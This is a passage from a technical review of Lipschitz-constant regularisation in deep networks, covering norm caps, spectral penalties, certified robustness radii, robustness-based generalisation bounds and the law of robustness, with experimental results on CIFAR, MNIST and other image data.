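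Two details suggest that the cap affects how training proceeds as well as which functions the network can represent. First, the sine function has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so a limit of 1 should not have ruled it out. Gouk and colleagues presume that the constrained optimisation failed to find a good fit. Second, all three norms measure length in the same way when there is one input and one output, yet networks with the same limit fitted the data differently depending on the norm. For the spectral norm, this is because the power method underestimates the norm. For the other two, the caps allow different sets of weight matrices, which probably made training proceed differently.

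### Results on photographs

The main tests train two networks, VGG19 and a 16-layer wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The wide residual network was much more accurate without a cap. Gouk and colleagues set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images to choose the caps. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, without and with a cap on the spectral norm.

| Network and data | Batch normalisation | 2018 preprint | 2021 journal version |
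|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | no | 88.39 → 88.98 | not included |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | yes | 90.45 → 93.25 | 90.43 → 92.57 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | no | 56.14 → 57.51 | not included |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | yes | 64.17 → 70.19 | 65.46 → 68.25 |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | yes | 95.33 → 95.64 | 95.13 → 95.32 |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-100 | yes | 78.30 → 78.98 | 77.94 → 79.00 |

The preprint gives a single figure per setting for these tests, with no measure of spread. The journal version averages results over five networks trained from different random starting weights and reports standard deviations, mostly between 0.15 and 0.45 points. The gains of 2.1 and 2.8 points for VGG19 are far larger than these deviations, but the gain of 0.19 points for the wide residual network on CIFAR-10 is about one standard deviation.

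The largest gain in the preprint, 6 points for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, fell by more than half in the journal version, where the baseline scored 1.3 points higher and the capped network 1.9 points lower. Besides the repeats, the two versions also differed slightly in the optimiser they used for this network. But when both networks also used dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, the capped network in the journal version was 5 points more accurate (71.76% against 66.75%).

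No norm was best in every case. In the journal version, the cap on column sums was best for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, with 69.59% accuracy, and the cap on row sums was best for the wide residual network, with 95.82% on CIFAR-10 and 79.39% on CIFAR-100. Picking the best of the three norms from each column of test results will overstate the benefit a little, because some of the differences between the norms are due to chance.

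The gains were smaller on easier data. On MNIST, capping raised a small convolutional network's accuracy from 99.29% to 99.41%. On a dataset of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, the best cap raised a VGG-style network's accuracy from 96.90% to 97.35%. The spectral cap slightly lowered a wide residual network's accuracy on the same data, from 97.97% to 97.93%.

### Small training sets and tables of numbers

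If the cap works by reducing overfitting, it should help most when data are scarce. Gouk and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found this pattern for VGG networks. With 5,000 training images, capped networks were about 10 percentage points more accurate than networks trained with the weaker baseline methods, and the difference shrank as the training set grew.

They found large gains on another small training set, SINS-10, which divides ImageNet photographs into ten groups, each with 9,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. Because the groups do not overlap, one can train on each and apply an ordinary significance test to the ten results. The spectral cap raised the accuracy of a VGG-style network from 63.73% to 69.96% and that of a wide residual network from 68.26% to 75.89%, and both gains were statistically significant. A penalty on large spectral norms, which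 had almost no effect on CIFAR, raised the wide residual network's accuracy even more than the cap did, to 76.85%.

The journal version also covers ten data sets in which each example is a row of numbers, such as measurements of a vehicle's outline. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The cap on row sums gave the highest average accuracy on eight of the ten sets, but its advantage over uncapped networks across all ten was not statistically significant. The choice of norm mattered a great deal on some sets. On a spoken-vowel recognition set, the row-sum cap raised accuracy from 86.21% to 90.86%, while the other two caps lowered it to about 83%.

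The limits need careful tuning. Gouk and colleagues multiplied all the limits of a tuned VGG19 network by a common factor and retrained it on CIFAR-100. Accuracy collapsed when the limits were slightly too low, but as they rose above the best values it declined only slowly, to the level of an uncapped network. The best limits also differed greatly between data sets, networks and norms, so those that work on one problem are a poor guide to the right limits for another.

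The preprint also states that a low limit gives a very small generalisation gap and that the gap widens as the limit rises. This would be the most direct evidence that the cap affects generalisation, but the accompanying plots show only accuracy on held-out images, and readers cannot calculate the gap without the training accuracy.

### Capping only the stretch that the data experience

*MaxGain* (Gouk, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2018), a related method, is based on the idea that photographs occupy a small part of the space of all pixel arrays, so a network only needs to vary slowly in that part. The gain of a layer on an input $x$ is $\|Wx\|/\|x\|$, the factor by which the layer's weight matrix $W$ stretches $x$. After each training step, the method finds the largest gain over the current batch and, if it exceeds a limit, rescales the matrix as layer-wise projection does. The largest gain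 over a batch can be smaller than the operator norm, so limiting it doesn't guarantee a bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant.

On the house-number dataset, the researchers plotted training and test accuracy against the limit. Both were poor at very low limits. As the limit rose, training accuracy approached 100%, while test accuracy peaked and then levelled off. Loosening the limit therefore widened the gap between them, mostly because training accuracy improved rather than because test accuracy fell.

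The gains in accuracy were similar in size to those from capping the norms. VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.29% to 90.75% without batch normalisation and from 90.80% to 91.76% with it. On SINS-10, a wide residual network's accuracy rose from 70.13% to 70.65%, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.332$).

The SINS-10 results also show that a regulariser's benefit depends heavily on the rest of the training set-up. Dropout raised the wide residual network's accuracy by nearly 5 points in the MaxGain experiments, but had no effect in the journal version of the projection paper, which used a similar network and the same images. An advantage of a few points for one regulariser may not carry over to other training settings, even within the same laboratory.

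### Penalties instead of limits

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) had earlier taken a softer approach, adding to the training loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. The gradient of this penalty reduces the largest singular value of each weight matrix and leaves the other directions almost unchanged. Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared singular values and so shrinks the matrix in every direction, which Yoshida and Miyato argue may destroy useful information about the input.

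For convolutions, they approximate the spectral norm by arranging the filter coefficients in a small matrix and computing the norm of that matrix. The result can be far from the norm of the convolution itself. For example, a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 square has nine coefficients of 1/9. The small matrix is a single row containing these coefficients, so its norm is 1/3. The convolution returns a uniformly grey image unchanged, so its true norm is 1. Gouk and colleagues compared the two norms for randomly chosen filters and found that they always differed widely.

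Yoshida and Miyato compared their penalty with weight decay on four combinations of network and data, using batches of 64 and 4,096 examples. Large batches speed up training on parallel hardware but tend to lower test accuracy. The test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
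| | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

With large batches, the spectral penalty was best every time, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Weight decay was slightly better in two of the four small-batch cases.

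They also measured the generalisation gap, defined as the smallest difference between training and test accuracy while test accuracy was above a set threshold. In the network-in-network experiment with small batches, the gap was 23.1 points without a penalty, 12.0 with weight decay and 9.0 with the spectral penalty. Although the spectral penalty narrowed the gap most, weight decay gave higher test accuracy in that experiment.

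Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017 to make classifiers harder to fool. Their method pushes all the singular values of a weight matrix towards 1, instead of only limiting the largest. After each training step, it replaces $W$ with $(1+\beta)W - \beta WW^\top W$ for a small number $\beta$. This changes a singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s - \beta s^3$, which lowers values above 1 and raises those below 1, whereas layer-wise projection never raises a singular value. A matrix whose singular values are all 1 is semi-orthogonal, and Luo and colleagues prove that it preserves the length of every vector perpendicular to those it maps to zero.

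### Penalising the whole product

Limiting each layer's norm separately avoids a problem with penalising the product of the norms, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues tried that penalty and found it difficult to train any deep network with it, probably because the product can become so large that the optimisation problem is badly conditioned.

*The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (Couellan, 2019) argues that limiting each layer separately is more restrictive than limiting the product across layers. If two layers each have a single weight and the product must not exceed 1, the weights could be 4 and 1/4, but separate limits of 1 would forbid this pair. A penalty on the product lets one layer grow as long as another shrinks, which Couellan expects to make the network more expressive.

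In a plain ReLU network, however, the extra weight settings that a product limit allows do not add any functions. ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, so layer weights of 4 and 1/4 give the same function as weights of 1 and 1. One can even out the norms in a deeper network in the same way, rescaling the biases to match. Separate limits of $\lambda$ on $d$ layers therefore allow the same functions as a limit of $\lambda^d$ on the product. Any difference between the two methods must come from how training proceeds or how strong the regularisation is.

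Couellan compared the two penalties on the small Boston house-price data set, using a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 20 units. The penalty on the product gave a lower validation error than the layer-by-layer penalty, with and without noise added to the inputs. But the final product of spectral norms was 12.3 with the penalty on the product, 13.5 with the layer-by-layer penalty and 10.0 with no penalty. The most accurate network had a higher product bound than the unpenalised one, so a lower bound cannot explain its accuracy.

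### Staying close to pretrained weights

In fine-tuning, one starts from a network trained on a large data set and continues training it on a small one. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, adapted layer-wise projection to this setting. Instead of capping the norm of each matrix $W_j$, they cap its distance from the pretrained matrix $W_j^0$. After each step, a matrix that has moved too far goes back along a straight line towards its starting point:

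$$W_j \leftarrow W_j^0 + \frac{W_j - W_j^0}{\max\!\left(1,\ \|W_j - W_j^0\|/\gamma_j\right)}.$$

The motivation is a generalisation bound that resembles those based on layer norms. Suppose every layer's largest row sum is at most $B_j$, before and after fine-tuning, and the matrix moves by at most $D_j$ in the same norm. For $L$ layers and $m$ training examples, the main part of the penalty is then proportional to

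$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{D_j}{B_j}\right)\prod_{j=1}^{L}2B_j.$$

Pretraining largely determines the product, but fine-tuning determines the distances $D_j$, so capping the distances is a practical way to reduce the penalty. An analogous bound with Frobenius norms has extra factors that grow with the resolution of the feature maps, so Gouk and colleagues prefer the row-sum norm for convolutions.

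In the experiments, the projection did better than both competing fine-tuning methods and penalties on the same distance. For linear models, a limit and a suitably chosen penalty lead to the same solution, but the proof requires a convex loss and an optimiser that reaches a stationary point. Neither condition normally holds for deep networks. A projection enforces its limit at every step whether or not they hold.

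These results are often closer to the theory than those on networks trained from scratch, but they provide little evidence about small Lipschitz constants. If a pretrained layer has norm 50 and fine-tuning can move its weights a distance of at most 1 in that norm, its final norm lies between 49 and 51. The network keeps nearly the same product bound, and the benefit comes from limiting how far the new data can change the network.

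### A change in the effective learning rate

Capping each layer's weights almost certainly made VGG19 more accurate in these experiments. It is less clear whether the smaller Lipschitz constant caused the improvement, because the cap also changes other things.

Capping the weights changes the size of the training steps relative to them. The output of a batch-normalised layer does not depend on the scale of the weights before it. If a cap holds those weights at half the size they would otherwise reach, the same absolute change in them has twice the effect on the output, so the gradient is twice as large. Each step of plain gradient descent is therefore four times as large relative to the weights. With Adam, the optimiser used for VGG19 in the journal version, the factor is about two, because Adam already compensates for the size of the gradient.

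The preprint cites van Laarhoven's finding that weight decay does not regularise batch-normalised networks and only changes the effective learning rate, which one could adjust directly. Gouk and colleagues don't apply this argument to their own method, but several of their results fit it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the spectral cap raised accuracy by 0.6 and 1.4 points without batch normalisation, and by 2.8 and 6.0 points with it. On the vowel data, the row-sum cap lowered accuracy from 82.27% to 76.41% without batch normalisation and raised it from 86.21% to 90.86% with it. During the first 120 passes through CIFAR-100, before the main reductions in the learning rate, the capped wide residual networks were clearly less accurate than the others, and caught up only afterwards. Overly large steps early in training would produce the same pattern.

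However, Gouk and colleagues cap the batch normalisation scales as well as the weights, which does restrict the function that the network computes. MaxGain gained more without batch normalisation (2.5 points) than with it (1 point), so the argument about scale cannot explain its success.

However, a cap can make optimisation easier even without batch normalisation. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) derives a maximum stable learning rate for each layer, which is inversely proportional to the top eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, where $X$ holds the layer's inputs. Reducing this eigenvalue by rescaling activations after each convolution made training at an unusually high learning rate more stable and more accurate, both for plain gradient descent and for Muon, a newer optimiser. The experiment did not cap weights, but capping a layer's weights also limits the size of the next layer's inputs.

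Tuning the learning rate separately for the capped and uncapped networks would distinguish the two explanations. But Gouk and colleagues used one schedule for all methods on a given network and data set, and tuned only the regularisers' settings.

### Smaller weights in general

Rescaling shrinks every singular value of a matrix, so layer-wise projection is similar to weight decay, and some of its benefit may come from smaller weights in general. Neither version of the paper includes weight decay among the methods in its tables. The closest substitute is Yoshida and Miyato's comparison of weight decay with a spectral penalty, which shrinks only the largest singular value. The two worked about equally well with small batches, but the spectral penalty had a consistent advantage with large batches, which general shrinkage does not explain.

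A more recent experiment suggests that the amount of shrinkage alone does not determine accuracy. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained residual networks with weight decay on a version of CIFAR-10 that contains a misleading colour cue. With batch normalisation, the weight norm fell by 66% and accuracy on images without the cue was 78.1%. With group normalisation, a similar technique that does not rely on batch averages, the norm fell by 67% but accuracy was only 50.5%. These figures come from a single random seed and an unusual task, and they do not compare weight decay with a cap on the spectral norm.

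### More settings to tune

The capped networks also had adjustable settings that the unregularised baseline lacked. Gouk and colleagues used an automated search on held-out images to tune separate limits for convolutional, fully connected and batch normalisation layers. Any extra setting, even an arbitrary one, gives such a search more chances to find a configuration that suits the data.

This explanation cannot account for the gains on VGG19. The same search tuned dropout and the spectral penalty, each with separate values for convolutions and fully connected layers. Neither improved VGG19 on CIFAR-10 by more than 0.03 points, while the spectral cap improved it by 2.1. The explanation remains plausible for the smallest gains, such as the cap's 0.19 points on the wide residual network, where dropout gained 0.33.

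## The case from robustness: stable predictions, margins and smooth fitting

A tiny, deliberately chosen change to a photograph can make an accurate network predict the wrong class. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and they call a network robust if such small changes do not alter its predictions. A small Lipschitz constant helps directly because it limits how much a small change to the input can change the network's scores. Luo and colleagues list both robustness and generalisation among the properties that Lipschitz continuity governs. But robustness to very small changes does not by itself ensure generalisation, because a new photograph may be far from every training photograph.

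### The certified radius

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant $L$ and classifies an image with margin $m$. Changing the image by a distance $d$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Ld$. The most damaging movement lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, $Ld/\sqrt{2}$ each, which closes the margin by $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

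$$d < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* to guarantee the predictions of large networks. With a constant of 2 and a margin of 1, the radius is about 0.35. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ applies when we measure the change in the scores by Euclidean length. If $L$ instead limits each score separately, the gap between two scores can shrink by up to $2Ld$, and the radius is $m/(2L)$.

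Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, including the product bound, gives a valid certificate, but a loose bound makes the certified radius much smaller than it could be. If the true constant is 2 and the product bound is 80, the radius we can certify falls from 0.35 to 0.009. An estimate from sampled Jacobians can't certify a radius, because it may be below the true constant.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured what shrinks the radius in a small, ordinarily trained network. Their upper bound on the constant was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest one near the data, and the smallest successful attack they found was at 1.82 times the distance predicted from the local slope. The factor of 40 may be somewhat too high, since a search can miss the steepest point. Even so, most of the loss came from the loose upper bound, and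 little from using a global constant instead of a local one.

They then trained networks to have larger radii by adding $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every score except that of the correct class. The correct class's score therefore has to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of $c$. If $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless for classification.

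A certificate guarantees that a single prediction is stable, whether or not it is right. A classifier that labels every image a cat has an infinite certified radius. To link certificates to accuracy, researchers measure the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a radius above some threshold. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use the common threshold of 36/255, or about 0.14, which a network with Lipschitz constant 1 reaches when its margin exceeds 0.20. This share can never exceed the ordinary test accuracy, but computing it requires the test labels, so it cannot serve as a generalisation measure.

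### From nearby points to a bound on the gap

Bartlett and colleagues' bounds limit how many different functions a network can compute. In *Robustness and Generalization*, Xu and Mannor (2010) instead built a theorem on the intuition that a test example close to a training example should have a similar loss.

They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells, without looking at the training data. A learning algorithm is $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust if, whenever a training example and another possible example lie in the same cell, the trained model's losses on the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

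$$|\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}| \le \varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The two terms correspond to two ways new examples can differ from the training set. A new example's loss can differ from that of the training examples in its cell by at most $\varepsilon$. New examples may also fall into the cells in different proportions, so a cell that holds 3% of the training examples might receive 4% of the new ones. A standard inequality for random counts shows that these discrepancies, summed over all cells, are unlikely to exceed the square root.

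Lipschitz continuity controls the first term. If the loss changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance and no cell is wider than $w$, then $\varepsilon = cw$. For a neural network whose loss is the absolute error, Xu and Mannor bound $c$ by the product of the layers' largest row sums and the activation functions' Lipschitz constants, which does not explicitly include the number of hidden units.

### Why the number of cells explodes

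The second term depends on how many cells it takes to cover the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. Cutting each pixel's range in half, which distinguishes only dark from light, already gives $2^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{236}$. Each cell still has a diagonal of 14, so a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 could vary by up to 14 within it.

Narrower cells reduce $\varepsilon$ but make $K$ even larger. With 60,000 examples and a largest loss of 1, the bound is informative only if there are fewer than about 43,000 cells. Each cell may contain only one label, so with ten classes the input space can be divided into at most about 4,300 regions. Halving every axis in 12 dimensions already produces 4,096.

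In the same calculation, if the Lipschitz constant doubles, the cells must be half as wide to keep $\varepsilon$ the same, which takes $2^d$ times as many cells in $d$ dimensions. Reducing the constant therefore tightens the bound considerably, but in high dimensions the bound starts out so large that no realistic reduction makes it informative. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013), a thesis on learning distance functions, calls bounds of this type generally loose for this reason. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) weakens the dependence on $\sqrt{K}$ by replacing the inequality for random counts with one that adapts to the observed data.

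Xu and Mannor also prove that an algorithm generalises, in the limit of unlimited data, if and only if it is "weakly robust", and they conclude that robustness is a fundamental requirement for learning. But weak robustness only means that the average loss on almost every fresh sample is no higher than the training loss, up to an error that vanishes as the samples grow. The definition doesn't involve distance, so the equivalence does not show that a network must be smooth to generalise.

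### Low-dimensional data and the Jacobian

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of pixel arrays. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$. About $(C/\rho)^k$ balls of radius $\rho$ can cover this surface, where $C$ depends on its size and shape. The number of cells needed to divide up the inputs therefore grows exponentially with $k$ instead of with the number of pixels.

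They also remove the first term of the bound. Suppose every training example is at least a distance $\rho$ from the nearest point where the predicted class changes. If the cells are no wider than $\rho$, the prediction is the same throughout any cell that contains a training example, and so is the error. For $N$ classes and $n$ training examples, this gives

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\cdot N\cdot 2^{k+1}\,C^k}{\rho^k\,n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

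The distance $\rho$ is a property of the network in input space, and the certified radius is a lower limit on it. Sokolić and colleagues tighten that limit by replacing the global Lipschitz constant with the largest Jacobian norm near the training example. The product of spectral norms gives a weaker limit, and the product of Frobenius norms a weaker one still. Depth and width affect the bound only through $\rho$.

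The bound is still far from useful on real data. With ten classes, ten intrinsic dimensions ($k = 10$), a surface constant only twice as large as $\rho$ and 60,000 examples, the first term is about 16. Reducing it to 1 would take about 14.5 million examples. Halving $\rho$ multiplies the first term by $2^{k/2}$, or 32. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same assumption about the data to analyse networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The bound of Bapu and colleagues avoids counting cells, but only because it uses the test examples.

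The analysis led Sokolić and colleagues to a regulariser that penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at each training example. They compared it with weight decay on MNIST and on LaRED, a set of depth images of hand gestures. On CIFAR-10 they added it to a network with batch normalisation. The table gives some of the test accuracies, in per cent.

| Data | Training examples | Without Jacobian penalty | With Jacobian penalty |
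|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.00 | 96.03 |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 99.10 | 99.35 |
| LaRED, same people | 2,000 | 61.40 | 63.56 |
| LaRED, same people | 50,000 | 97.18 | 97.54 |
| LaRED, new people | 50,000 | 45.12 | 46.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.86 | 66.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.44 | 88.95 |

The penalty helped in every case, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it helped most when data were scarce, as expected of a method that reduces overfitting. The gesture results also show that accuracy depends heavily on test examples lying close to training examples. Accuracy fell by about half for people who were not in the training set, and lower sensitivity recovered less than two percentage points of that loss.

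A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers trained networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST images, fixing the length of each neuron's incoming weight vector. Almost all the networks fitted the training set perfectly, and the deeper and wider ones were more accurate on new images. The products of layer norms grew with depth, which would wrongly suggest that deeper networks generalise worse. The largest Jacobian norm over the training images fell with depth and width, which the researchers offer as an explanation for the better accuracy. But the largest Jacobian norm over the test images rose with depth, so the explanation works only if one measures sensitivity on the training images.

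### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, approached smoothness from the other direction. They asked how small a network's Lipschitz constant can be if the network has to fit noisy training data. Their answer is that fitting $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with $p$ adjustable parameters needs a constant of at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. More precisely, let the noise in the labels have variance $\sigma^2$. With high probability, every function in the family whose average squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ that satisfies

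$$L \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms.

For MNIST, $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$. A network with a million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about $\sqrt{47.04} \approx 7$, up to the hidden factors. With only 60,000 parameters, one per image, the figure is 28. It falls to 1 at $nd$ parameters, or about 47 million.

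The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy and that the network fits them more closely than the noise level. Without noise, a smooth function might fit the data perfectly even with few parameters. The theorem also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that small changes to them cause limited changes in the output. Bubeck and Sellke show why some such limit is necessary by constructing a three-layer network whose single parameter stores an enormous list of functions.

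The last assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. It requires every function with a small Lipschitz constant to be nearly constant on almost all of them:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

With $d = 784$ and $c = L = 1$, the chance that the output differs from its average by 0.5 or more is below $10^{-42}$. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy the condition when scaled to a length of about 1, and mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.

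In outline, the proof assigns each input a random label of 1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is almost constant, so the chance that it fits all $n$ labels is only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The family has a reasonable chance of containing a function that fits the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

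For networks of $D$ layers, the basic version of the argument replaces $p$ with $Dp$. If the product of layer norms is bounded, the logarithm of that bound replaces the factor $D$. Layer norms therefore matter much less in this theorem than in the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues.

### Smooth fitting and new data

The law concerns the training data, and a function can meet its requirements while being useless on new data. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a function to show that about $nd$ parameters are enough. It has a smooth bump at each training point, with height equal to the label, and each bump falls to zero within a distance of 1. If the points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, they are almost certainly more than 1 apart, so the function fits every label and has a moderate Lipschitz constant. But a new point will almost certainly be more than 1 from every training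 point too, and there the function returns zero, whatever the correct label is.

The same proof also gives a generalisation bound. For a family of functions with constant at most $L$, the gap is at most of the order of

$$L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

plus terms that do not depend on $L$. For the MNIST example this is 0.15 when $L = 1$ and about 1 when $L = 7$. Without the help of isoperimetry, counting parameters gives $\sqrt{p/n}$, or about 4. This supports the view that a small constant narrows the gap, and it uses the network's true constant instead of the product bound, though only for inputs that satisfy isoperimetry.

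The law follows from this bound. No predictor can have an average squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data, because the noise is unpredictable. A network with a training error of $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ therefore has a gap of at least $\varepsilon$, and the bound allows such a gap only if $L$ is large enough. So the law describes networks that have memorised some of the noise. It also suggests that a cap could help when labels are noisy, because a network that is small enough for its cap cannot memorise the noise. The law does not establish whether such a network can still learn the true pattern.

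Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and co-authors on robust MNIST classifiers, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In those experiments, accuracy on adversarially altered test images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a smooth fit needs one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks for that task had at most about a billion at the time. These estimates depend heavily on the chosen dimension. With $d = 15$ instead of 784, the Lipschitz constant in the million-parameter example drops from 7 to about 1. The experiments measured robust test accuracy, whereas the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke describe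 how these quantities are related as an open problem.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes first the isoperimetry condition and then the noise condition. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to log-concave inputs, which include Gaussians and uniform distributions over convex shapes. It also restates the original theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. With that factor, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant in the million-parameter example is at most about 0.013. The figure of 7 therefore shows how the requirement scales and is not a proven minimum for MNIST.

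### Lower sensitivity with lower accuracy

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples usually do worse on ordinary images than normally trained networks, which suggests that low sensitivity is not enough for good generalisation. The standard method, adversarial training, alters each training image within a small distance to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared several training methods on image data. Adversarial training and two related methods produced the networks that were most robust and least sensitive around the data, but these networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy on both ordinary and altered images.

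This counts against a simple link between local sensitivity and the generalisation gap, although the methods differ from ordinary training in other ways too. Adding dropout to two of them narrowed the gaps and improved both ordinary and robust test accuracy, so without dropout their models had overfitted considerably despite low sensitivity.

The gap between training and test performance is largest for robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under any small change an adversary makes. Madry and co-authors found a gap of up to 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, examined whether theory based on layer norms can account for this. Earlier bounds on the robust gap were much larger than those on the ordinary gap, and they contained extra terms. One of these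 terms grew without limit unless the loss was steep at every input, even though a robust network's loss should change little when the input changes slightly.

Xiao and colleagues proved a bound without the extra terms. It is the same as the ordinary bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, except that the largest input length $B$ becomes $B+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the adversarial change. For images of length 10 and changes of length 0.5, the penalty rises by 5%, which is too little to explain a robust gap of up to 50 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may also affect the layer norms in the bound. If it raises their product, then the product bound rises while sensitivity near the data falls, and the two measures would lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about how smooth the network is.

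### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

Some researchers have argued that robustness must reduce accuracy, because images of different classes can be so close together that no smooth function separates them. Yang and colleagues checked this by finding the closest pair of images with different labels in each of four data sets. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

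| Data set | Closest pair within training set | Closest test–training pair | Usual adversarial change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In every case, the closest pair is more than twice as far apart as the usual adversarial change, so altering both images by that much cannot make them identical. For the house numbers and Restricted ImageNet, this holds after removing a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

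They then proved that a smooth and accurate classifier exists whenever images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by $r$, and predicts the class with the lowest score. Each score has Lipschitz constant $1/r$. An image of a cat has a cat score of 0 and scores of at least 2 for all other classes. A change of size $r$ moves each score by at most 1, so the cat score is still no higher than any other. For CIFAR-10, the measured separation gives $r = 0.106$, so the Lipschitz constant is about 9.4 and the guaranteed distance is more than three times the usual adversarial change.

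Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the data. They measured finite samples, so rarer images of different classes might be closer together than the ones they measured. The more serious limitation is that the classifier uses the distances to every possible image of each class, and nobody knows those distances. The theorem shows that a smooth and accurate function exists, but not that a learning algorithm can find it from 50,000 examples.

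Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which this difference is decisive. Each input has $d-1$ coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern of signs. The last coordinate is tiny, for example 0.01 or −0.01, but its sign gives the label. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate labels every unperturbed input correctly and needs no training data. But an adversary can erase the coordinate with a change of 0.01, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule to the other coordinates. Since the rule is arbitrary, examples of some patterns give no information about the labels of others.

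With 60,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 dimensions and about 4.2 million patterns. The training set covers at most 1.4% of them, and a robust learner can only guess on the rest. The classes are well separated, so a smooth and perfectly accurate classifier exists, as Yang and colleagues' theorem requires. Smooth learning therefore needs exponentially many examples for some problems, and the exponential number of cells in Xu and Mannor's bound is not just an artefact of the proof. The example also shows how a cap on the Lipschitz constant can reduce ordinary accuracy. A network needs a constant of 100 to turn values of 0.01 and −0.01 into scores of 1 and −1, so combining a strict cap with a large required margin would rule out the easy and accurate solution.

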